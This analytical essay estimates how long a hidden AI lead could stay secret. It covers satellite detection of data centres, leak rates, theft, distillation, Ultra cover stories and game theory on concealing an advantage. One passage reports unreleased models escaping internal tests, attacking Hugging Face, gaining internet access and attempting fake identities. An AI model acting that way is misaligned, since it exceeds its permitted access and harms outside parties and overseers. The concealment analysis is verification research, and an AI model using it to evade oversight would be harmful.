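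Company accounts are the last evidence to appear, after the money has been spent. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 50-megawatt site would cost about $1.9 billion. That would stand out in a small company's accounts, but it is less than 1% of what the largest cloud companies together planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

### How Epoch AI estimates power

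Epoch AI looks in satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate how much electricity the computers use, and then the number of chips.

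Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact. Its analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

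In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Omaha case is a partial answer to their point about power. But estimating the number of chips still requires guessing their type, and Epoch AI usually bases that guess on what the owner was buying at the time. The method also fails for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

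Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* surveyed 13 large American sites. In November 2025 these held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. A year later the figure was 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The remaining computing power isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI studies the largest sites first and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges missing many sites under 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of computing power.

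Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre, with a power capacity of about 946 MW in September 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% as much computing capacity. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the largest sites are becoming harder to hide.

### What could fit in 50 megawatts

A 50 MW site is small enough for Epoch AI to miss and still large enough to matter. An H100 needs about 1.4 kW once its share of the servers and network is included, so 50 MW of computing equipment could hold about 36,000 of them. That is more than twice as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and spends 40% of that on useful work, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) gives

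36,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

This is about six times the estimate for GPT-4 and a quarter of that for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Nvidia's B200, the generation that xAI installed at Colossus 2, draws up to 1.2 kW. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the equipment, which gives about 2.1 kW per chip, so the site would hold about 24,000 of them. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed above. In the same 100 days, they would perform about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, 70% more than H100s would. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. If the chips stayed equally busy, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^26, roughly four fifths of the Grok 4 estimate.

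(If the 50 MW also has to cover cooling and other losses, all these totals fall by between 17% and 29%.)

A holder with one such site could train a model comparable to the best of 2025, or a better one if the holder had better algorithms. The site would have only about a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2, so it makes more sense for secret research than for outspending companies that build openly.

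### Capacity is visible, but use is not

A company with large, well-known data centres can do secret research without a hidden one, by reassigning chips that had been serving customers. The building, the cooling towers and the owner stay the same, and the electricity bill may hardly change. Outsiders learned from OpenAI's own announcement about its 2026 shift towards running coding models internally.

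Outsiders often don't know which company is using a data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site may be confidential. Epoch AI described these arrangements as "sometimes" secret in November 2025 and now describes them as "often" secret.

Outsiders might be able to estimate how many chips a company is using in secret by estimating how many it has and subtracting the number it needs for its customers and known research. Something similar has worked for a whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the chips that China had obtained by every route, while a companion article estimated how many China would need to train and run its models. The two articles independently arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

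The method is much too coarse to detect a secret project inside one company. Suppose a company has data centres with 1 GW of computing equipment. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, they could fall anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.4 GW. A 50 MW project is 5% of the true total, well within that error. Even moving 300 MW might not stand out. Estimates of how much computing power customers use are probably worse, since outsiders have to guess the size of the models, the length of the answers and the efficiency of the software. If the company finds a way to answer the same questions with half the computing power, it can move half the chips that serve customers to research without any customer noticing.

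A very large transfer of chips from serving customers to a secret project would be harder to hide. Customers might face slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices, but a sudden rise in demand has the same effects. Accounts may help a little more, because companies usually record the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research. If a listed company's research costs jumped while its sales stayed flat, investors would ask why. But it could be several months before they saw the figures, and the accounts would not distinguish a secret project from ordinary research. If the company took the chips from its other research teams instead, neither the research total nor the customer total would change.

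Someone has to get inside the building or the company to find out what the chips are doing, because satellites can't show it. Proposals for international AI agreements include installing cameras, measuring power and network traffic next to the chips, and rerunning some of the work that a developer has declared. Employees can also tell outsiders what the chips are being used for.

### How a state might hide a whole site

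A government has more ways to hide a data centre than a company does. It can keep permits secret, order its utilities to say nothing, guard the construction site and close the airspace above it. It can also build in places where a company could not.

The seabed is a possible but poor place to hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a run on 100,000 H100s, which would need about 150 MW. It concludes that a state could supply the power and that seawater would make cooling easy. Maintenance is the main problem. While training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule under the sea. Construction would also attract attention,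 because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables and others can track them. The paper considers it more likely that a state would build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry.

Figures in *How to Catch a GPU* suggest that an industrial disguise might work. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 43% of larger ones. A builder could therefore make the towers look normal by putting the chips in a much bigger building than they need. Electricity use alone would not identify an AI data centre, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night, and some in the United States use up to 500 MW.

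A state could hide the power supply as well. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate as much as a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. A military reactor could run a site that size without a grid connection. They also warn that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other tunnels or bunkers.

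### The Beijing Military City claim

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex of roughly 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025) traces the report to satellite images from Planet Labs. According to Asia Times, at least 100 cranes were at work and guards kept the newspaper's reporters away. Military experts expected the complex to contain bunkers for China's leaders. The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing* quotes Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who saw signs of several possible underground facilities and passages but said a fuller assessment would need more information.

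Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, writing in a personal capacity, later suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that this could be an AI site. He notes that the complex is big enough for a very large data centre, that its military purpose explains the tight security, and that the builders appear to be digging underground. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also argues that training works better on one large campus than on several distant ones, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

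All of this shows that the site would be suitable, but so would many other large military bases. Webster found no public signs of AI computing facilities there, though he calls his search preliminary and says he isn't a specialist. He adds that China would try to conceal the evidence if it had such a programme. That is true, but it means the lack of evidence can hardly count against his theory, which then has little to support it. A command centre explains the guards, the tunnels and the location near the capital without any AI. Better evidence would be a power supply of hundreds of megawatts, or large deliveries of chips and cooling equipment.

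The case is more useful as an example of what satellites can reveal. Work began in mid-2024, and within about seven months a newspaper had published images of one of China's most sensitive construction sites. The images showed the site's location and size, but its purpose was still open to dispute.

### How likely is detection?

Published estimates of how easily a data centre can be found depend heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate sites as small as about 10,000. Their plan relies on domestic authorities to find smaller sites, because they can demand sales records and interview technicians. These powers would help if a company were hiding a site from its own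 government, but hardly at all if the government were hiding it from a foreign rival.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They agree that satellites can reliably find an undisguised site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. But they think nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Recognising data centres in a set of images is also easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of suspected sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do much better than the public research.

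Counting chips puts an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, even if nobody finds the building that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet matched to a company, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could not be much larger than that, and would probably be far smaller, since the missing chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

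AI Futures Project estimated how many chips China could hide under the conditions of *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the result. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in the earlier count. The forecasters say they remain very uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions.

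A state that hid this much would still be far behind in computing power. Colossus 2 alone could hold around a million H100-equivalents if filled with B200s, about ten times as many as the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the forecasters' calculation that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes an agreement that also slows the spread of better algorithms. Without one, the project would take less time.

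Hidden sites may matter more for research than for training the largest models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A state could look for better algorithms at a small secret site and then use them in its large, well-known data centres, where foreign analysts might see no change even if they watched every day.

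## How leaks, theft and imitation end a lead

The people who use a data centre's chips know what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot show, and any of them can reveal it. A leak ends the secrecy time, S. The holder is still ahead but has to deal with whoever objects. Theft ends the lead time, L, and may leave the secrecy intact, because the thief has no reason to announce it and the victim may not notice. Imitation also ends L, since rivals can reach the same level through their own work without ever learning that someone got there first.

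### The chance that someone talks

Suppose each insider has the same chance, q, of leaking in a given year and decides independently of the others. One insider stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − q, so N insiders all stay quiet for t years with probability (1 − q)^(N × t). This gives

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t).

If q, each person's chance of leaking the secret in a year, is 1%, a secret that 50 people share has a 22% chance of getting out within half a year. With 3,000 people, a leak is nearly certain. If q is 10%, even the group of 50 has a 93% chance of a leak in that time.

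Nobody has measured q for AI companies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated a similar rate from three American secrets that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which came out after about six years. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The third was unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which a scientist there exposed about six years after the bureau learned of it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the leak rate from that time and the number of people involved. His estimates range from about 4 leaks per million insiders a year for PRISM to 245 per million for the FBI.

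The simple formula gives these chances of a leak within half a year:

| Yearly chance per insider | 50 insiders | 500 insiders | 3,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 0.6% | 6% | 31% |
| 1% | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A company with a covert lead may need to keep it secret for only a few months. At the leak rate Grimes estimated from the PRISM case, 3,000 people would almost certainly keep quiet for that long. Grimes wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed, and his rates make exposure likely over decades.

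Grimes's leak rates could be too low or too high. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 people at the National Security Agency, although far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 300 knew, the rate per person would be about a hundred times higher, though still only 0.04% a year. But he used only secrets that came out, which he concedes may make leaks look more common than they are.

Grimes's formula also has a flaw that matters for large groups. It uses the probability that at least one person leaks in a year as the expected number of leaks per year, so that number can never exceed 1. If 3,000 insiders each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, one would expect 30 leaks, but the formula gives at most one. It therefore never puts the chance of exposure within half a year above 39%, however many people know the secret. His *Correction* (2016) fixed a different error, which affected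 groups whose size changes over time, and left this limit in place. The limit makes little difference at the low leak rates he used.

### What the simple model leaves out

People who work together tend to become alarmed at the same time. Suppose a company has 50 insiders, and there is an even chance that they trust the company or that something has frightened them. If they trust it, each has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year; if they are frightened, each has a 10% chance. The average is about 5%, and if each insider independently had that chance, the probability of a leak within half a year would be 73%. With shared moods it is only 48%, because almost nobody talks when the staff are content. A company can therefore keep a secret for a long time and then lose it within days of a frightening test result.

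A company can also screen its staff, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and keep the people most likely to leak off the project. This lowers q for those who remain. But an employee dismissed after learning the secret still knows it and may now have a grievance, and people who quit still count as insiders too. Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) that some staff at leading AI companies were quitting in protest or going public with their worries.

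A leak also has to convince someone. If only one leak in ten does, a q of 10% works like a q of 1%, and the chance that 50 insiders expose the secret within half a year falls from 93% to 22%. Warnings can be ignored for years. In the FBI case, the scientist, Frederic Whitehurst, sent several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997 to his superiors, who ignored them. Several people who say the same thing at once are harder to dismiss, so the shared alarm that makes leaks come in bursts also makes them more believable.

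### Did AI workers make secrets easier to keep?

Replacing human researchers with AI reduces N, the number of insiders in the formula. At a rate of 1%, going from 3,000 insiders to 50 lowers the chance of a leak from near certainty to 22%. The events of 2026 are only a partial test of this argument, because AI had taken over much of the coding by then but large human staffs still knew what the models could do.

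More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills for the Axios investigation of unreleased models. If 3,000 people knew about the models, two dozen would be 0.8% of them, for a single news story. The 3,000 is only an illustration, and some of the sources may not have been employees, but the figure suggests that q at AI companies is much closer to 1% than to any of Grimes's rates. In June, two people described a staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set out the release plan for GPT-5.6, according to The Information. Both cases are imperfect guides to a model whose existence is secret, because talking about a model the company has already acknowledged takes less courage, and a company that was hiding something would tell fewer people.

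The open letter that AI employees published on 28 July is weaker evidence. Its signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) counted more than 1,100 of them, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, and Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes…* (2026) later gave the number as 1,386. The letter shows that many insiders are worried and will say so under their own names. But it disclosed no secrets, and signing it hardly defied management, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed.

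Carelessness also exposes models. Anthropic left details of Claude Mythos in an unsecured data store, according to Fortune headlines listed by the AI business blog SmarterX. Fortune recalled in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) that it had published the story a few weeks before Anthropic announced the model. NDTV reported in March that Anthropic had meanwhile warned the government privately, which fits Kokotajlo's prediction that a company would tell officials before the public.

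The models themselves caused the most striking disclosures. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August technical report. Silencing its staff could not have kept the incident secret, because the victim was an outside company that had already disclosed the breach. In September, another internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, Infobae reports.

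Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in internal tests, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber testing. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake online identities. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in which Anthropic put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated workplaces, where some leaked confidential information. The researchers designed these situations to put the models under pressure, so the results don't show how often models would leak information in ordinary work.

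AI workers remove one source of leaks, the person who tells a journalist. But as of 2026 they have added another, because a model capable enough to be worth hiding may also be capable of revealing its own existence. A holder could reduce this risk by not giving its models hacking tasks or any connection to the outside, but it would then know less about what they can do, and the restrictions would hinder some of the research it wants from them. Better control methods might eventually remove the risk.

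### Stealing a model and stealing ideas

If a rival steals a model's weights, the holder immediately loses its lead in training but keeps its advantage in chips. If the holder can then make two months of ordinary progress in each calendar month while the thief makes one, it will be three months ahead again after three months. The benefit of the theft therefore fades quickly when the holder is progressing fast, unless the thief can keep stealing newer weights.

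Stolen ideas help a thief more slowly than stolen weights do. A better training method is of no use until the thief has trained its own model with it, which takes time and chips, but it can then use the method in every later model. Ideas are also harder to guard. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, so a company can limit who reads them and watch for large transfers. Researchers have to know an idea to work with it, and they can carry it out of the building in their heads.

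AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the security levels that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, devised for protecting advanced models. Level 1 protects against amateur hackers and untargeted attacks. Each higher level assumes an attacker who is more skilled, more focused and better funded. Level 5 must withstand the most capable state espionage organisations, which can have more than 1,000 staff, spend years on one operation, and combine hacking with recruited insiders and tampered hardware.

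An early version of the article said that any national AI project would need level 5. A correction limits this to projects for which keeping out a state's highest-priority operations is critical. A covert lead in superhuman AI would surely meet that condition, at least once the rival state had heard of it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says most of a lab's staff could work outside the strictest rules because they don't need to read the full weights. This makes level 5 more practical, but it mainly protects the weights, and researchers working outside those rules would still know many of the ideas.

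Vetting every researcher would be difficult. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and a government background check can take months or years. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that leading engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. After Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive decisions and monitoring all its staff for unusual behaviour. AI companies could adopt both measures without moving anyone.

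The best-documented theft is of designs. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* dates his first uploads to May 2022 and Google's discovery of unauthorised uploads to December 2023, about nineteen months later. That gap is longer than most estimates of how long an AI lead would last.

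The evidence for stolen weights is much weaker. Insiders told Harris and Harris, in an investigation that ended in early 2024, that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher mentioned a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it really wanted. Their views deserve to be taken seriously, but computer security teams routinely assume a breach, and none of these statements identifies a particular stolen model. A successful theft might leave no public trace, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened.

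### How rivals catch up on their own

Rivals often catch up without stealing anything. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's Logan Graham expected others to release models with similar capabilities in six to eighteen months, and OpenAI was already working on one, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez a similar figure: if OpenAI were withholding a breakthrough, it or another company would probably have it in a product six months later. Companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers tend to try the same things at about the same time, and secrecy does little to prevent that.

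A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that Chinese companies were distilling leading US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

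People dispute whether distillation is theft. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and its critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development. Distillation usually copies a model's behaviour into a different set of weights, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it treats distillation as a way to partly reconstruct the original weights. The copy can be much weaker than the original on anything the collected answers didn't cover.

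As a result, public imitators stay fairly close. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. One such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, alarmed Washington in July although it still trailed the leading American models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the model's ability came from distillation rather than the company's own research.

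Imitators are four months behind released models and usually further behind hidden ones. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open model matches it in September. The lag is four months counted from the release, but the company had the model eight months before the imitators did. If it worked at double its earlier pace during those eight months, it made progress that would previously have taken sixteen.

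Distillation can't shorten the first four months, because a model with no outside users gives outsiders no answers to copy. Hiding a model therefore protects it from imitation in a way that releasing it with strict terms of use does not. The protection may be incomplete, though, because if a company trains a public model on data from a hidden one, anyone who distils the public model also copies a little of the hidden one. Anthropic said in August that it was using its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

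The eight-month figure also assumes that imitators start from the released model. A rival working independently might reach the same level in March, before the release, which would end the lead after two months no matter what the company hid. Secrecy therefore lengthens a lead over imitators much more than a lead over close rivals.

Even a good imitation may leave the holder ahead in how much AI it can run. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer adds that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. A holder with that advantage could lose its secrets and still pull ahead again. (The leak of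 Liang's remarks is also a small piece of evidence that Chinese companies have trouble keeping quiet.)

### How long each audience would stay in the dark

Some outsiders learn of a secret lead sooner than others. Members of Congress seem to have learned about the unreleased models much as the public did. After the Axios investigation, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn…*. Rival companies hear more, and earlier. Harris and Harris found Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to the next advance.

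The ranges below are rough judgements of how long an American company could hide a model that a few hundred of its staff use. Each range covers the time from the day the model is ready until the audience has good reason to believe the company has a large lead. A guarded state project with fewer insiders could stay hidden longer.

| Audience | Time hidden | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
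| The public | 2–9 months | AI Futures Project's guess of 3–9 months before a normal announcement; the early press report on Mythos; staff who talked to Mills | The companies in these cases were not trying hard to hide, and nobody can count the models that stayed hidden |
| The legislature | 2–9 months | Members of Congress reacted to the same news story as everyone else | Some members may get confidential briefings, and others may not believe a leak |
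| Rival companies | 1–3 months | Gossip, staff who change jobs, and the quick report of OpenAI's staff meeting | Rumours mix with hype, and hearing of an advance does not reveal the method |
| Allied governments | 1–9 months | Britain tests some models itself; other allies depend on the press or on Washington | The company chooses which models to submit for testing |
| Hostile intelligence services | 0–3 months | Security staff assume that China is already inside; Ding went unnoticed for over a year | The sources are mostly anonymous, and a spy in the company may not know about the project |

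## When using a hidden advantage gives it away

The holder of a hidden advantage can avoid leaks, theft and imitation and still give itself away by using the advantage. If a trading firm wins far too often, or a navy keeps turning up at its enemy's secret meeting points, the losing side will eventually ask how. The Allies had this problem with Ultra for most of the Second World War.

### How the Allies protected Ultra

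Ultra came from German messages enciphered on a machine called Enigma, and in early 1942 the German navy cut off part of it by accident. It gave its submarines at sea a new cipher without suspecting that the British had broken the old one, and Allied codebreakers could not read the new one until December. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, reports that in May and June of that year a single group of six submarines intercepted five of six westbound convoys. For two months in 1941, when the British had captured cipher settings, the Germans had attacked only one of about fifty North Atlantic convoys. (Germany had also stepped up its submarine campaign by 1942, so the new cipher explains only part of the difference.)

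To avoid losing Ultra for good, the Allies limited who saw it. Commanders received a single copy of each report and had to return it to be destroyed. The Allies encrypted the reports with a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once, which nobody could hope to break. They also often attributed the information to "Boniface", an invented agent in the German command offices, so that a German who came across a report would look for a spy instead of changing the cipher machines.

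Under the strictest rule, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of both sides' codebreaking, commanders could use Ultra only if they had a second source to serve as a cover story, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio fix on a ship's position. If they had none, they had to let the opportunity pass.

A cover story works by giving the enemy an innocent explanation that accounts for the evidence almost as well as the true one. Suppose a German investigator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Allies are reading Enigma. Allied warships then appear at a secret meeting point, which is three times as likely if the Allies are reading Enigma as if they are not. Each such incident should triple his odds, and after seven he should think the cipher is more likely broken than not. If a talkative prisoner could explain each incident nearly as well, so that it is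 only 1.1 times as likely if the cipher is broken, the investigator would need 73 incidents to reach the same conclusion.

Some uses of Ultra were also much less likely than others to raise German suspicion. When the British steered a convoy around waiting submarines, the Germans saw only empty sea. Sinking the tankers that supplied Rommel's army in North Africa was riskier, because the Germans had to explain how the British had found ships whose routes and schedules were secret.

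Historians find it hard to say how much the Allies gave up to protect Ultra. As Deutsch points out, the cover sources often contributed real information, and commanders had to rely on memory because the reports had been destroyed. F. W. Winterbotham, whose 1974 book made the secret famous, also wrote from memory and sometimes exaggerated, so dramatic stories of sacrifices need better evidence than his account.

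### Why the Germans explained away the signs

The Germans noticed that information was getting out, and their intelligence services investigated several times during the war. Each time they concluded that the enemy could not be reading Enigma regularly. Their experts relied on statistics, since the machine allowed more than 15 trillion substitutions for each letter, and they blamed every other possible source, including their own radio operators. Ratcliff thinks the main fault lay with the organisations, which would not admit mistakes or ask for help investigating them.

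Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still denied in 1970 that the Allies had broken Enigma. He argued that they would never have kept quiet about such a success, and that signs of it would have appeared in the Allied messages his service deciphered. Both arguments assumed that the Allies were careless. The Allies had kept quiet for decades, and his service could not have found signs of Ultra, the intelligence they gained from German messages, in Allied messages it was unable to read.

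The British made the same mistake. The Germans read British naval codes for years, and the Royal Navy ignored mounting signs of it. In 1943, the British used Ultra to read a message from the German submarine command to its boats, which showed that the command's information came from deciphered British signals. The Royal Navy finally accepted that its codes were broken, and the British changed them. The Germans lost a valuable source because they acted on it without a cover story, and the British caught them only because they had a hidden advantage of their own.

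An AI company could not count on this much disbelief. Reports of powerful unreleased models were already common in 2026, so a rival might reasonably start by assuming a 20% chance that a particular company was hiding a large lead. If the rival weighed each incident as the German investigator did, it would need two incidents instead of seven to find a hidden lead more likely than not, or 15 instead of 73 if the company had a good cover story for each.

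### A game in which using information reveals it

In the 1960s the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when a player should use private information against an opponent who watches every move. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains their result with small examples. In each, two players repeat a game many times, and whatever one wins the other loses. Before the first round, a fair coin toss determines whether the game is in state A or state B, and only one player sees the result. In every round the informed player chooses a row while the rival chooses a column. Each then sees the other's choice, but the rival does not see the score.

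In the standard example, the informed player can win in only one cell of the table, and the state determines which:

| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Informed player plays top | 1 in state A, 0 in state B | 0 |
| Informed player plays bottom | 0 | 0 in state A, 1 in state B |

If they play only once, the informed player should play top in state A and bottom in state B. The rival doesn't know which column to avoid and guesses wrong half the time, so the informed player wins 1/2 on average. But the choice of row reveals the state. If the rival sees top, it knows the state is A and can play right in every later round, so the informed player wins nothing in those rounds.

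The informed player can instead ignore the coin and choose a row at random in every round. The row then suits the state only half the time, and the expected win is 1/4 whatever the rival does. But the rival learns nothing from watching, so the informed player can keep averaging 1/4 per round indefinitely. Over ten rounds, ignoring the information guarantees an expected total of 2.5, compared with 0.5 for using it from the start.

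If the informed player knows that there will be exactly ten rounds, it can do slightly better by ignoring the coin for nine rounds and using it in the tenth. This guarantees 2.75, because the rival has no later round in which to exploit what it has learned. A holder that knows when a contest will end therefore has a reason to save its secret for the end.

The result changes if the wins become losses, so that the informed player loses 1 at top left in state A and at bottom right in state B, and nothing elsewhere. It can now avoid every loss by playing bottom in A and top in B. The rival works out the state after one round but can do nothing about it. Ignoring the coin would lose the informed player an average of 1/4 a round, so it should use the information fully from the first round. Whether to hold back an advantage depends on whether the rival can exploit what its use reveals.

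In other games, the informed player does best by revealing part of the truth. Renault gives an example in which the player can guarantee only 0 per round by revealing either everything or nothing, but can guarantee 1 per round by revealing part. The player picks a row at random at the start, with a 75% chance of picking the one that suits the true state, and then plays that row every round. The rival comes to think one state three times as likely as the other, and a quarter of the time it favours the wrong one.

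Aumann and Maschler's general rule covers all three games. It starts with a curve showing what the informed player could guarantee per round by ignoring the information, for every belief the rival might hold about the state. A string stretched over the top of the curve from one end to the other forms what mathematicians call the concave hull. The string's height at the rival's starting belief is what the informed player can guarantee per round in the long run. The player should reveal nothing if the string touches the curve at that belief, and otherwise should reveal just enough to move the rival's belief to a point where they touch.

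If p is the rival's probability that the state is A, the curve in the standard example is p(1 − p), which is shaped like a hill. The string therefore lies on the curve everywhere, and hiding the advantage is always best. With the signs reversed, the curve is shaped like a valley. The string then runs straight across and touches the curve only at the two ends, where the rival is certain of the state, so using the advantage fully is best.

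*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends the rule for what the informed player can guarantee to cover any payoff that depends only on the long run. It also shows that this player never needs to reveal information gradually and can instead reveal it once, at the start. But the result does not cover players who value early gains more than later ones, as a company in a race usually does.

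The informed player also has to know what the rival believes. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, proved that Aumann and Maschler's results no longer hold without this knowledge. The British were unusually well informed about their rival's beliefs, because they learned much of what the Germans knew and suspected through Ultra. An AI company would probably know much less about its rivals' suspicions.

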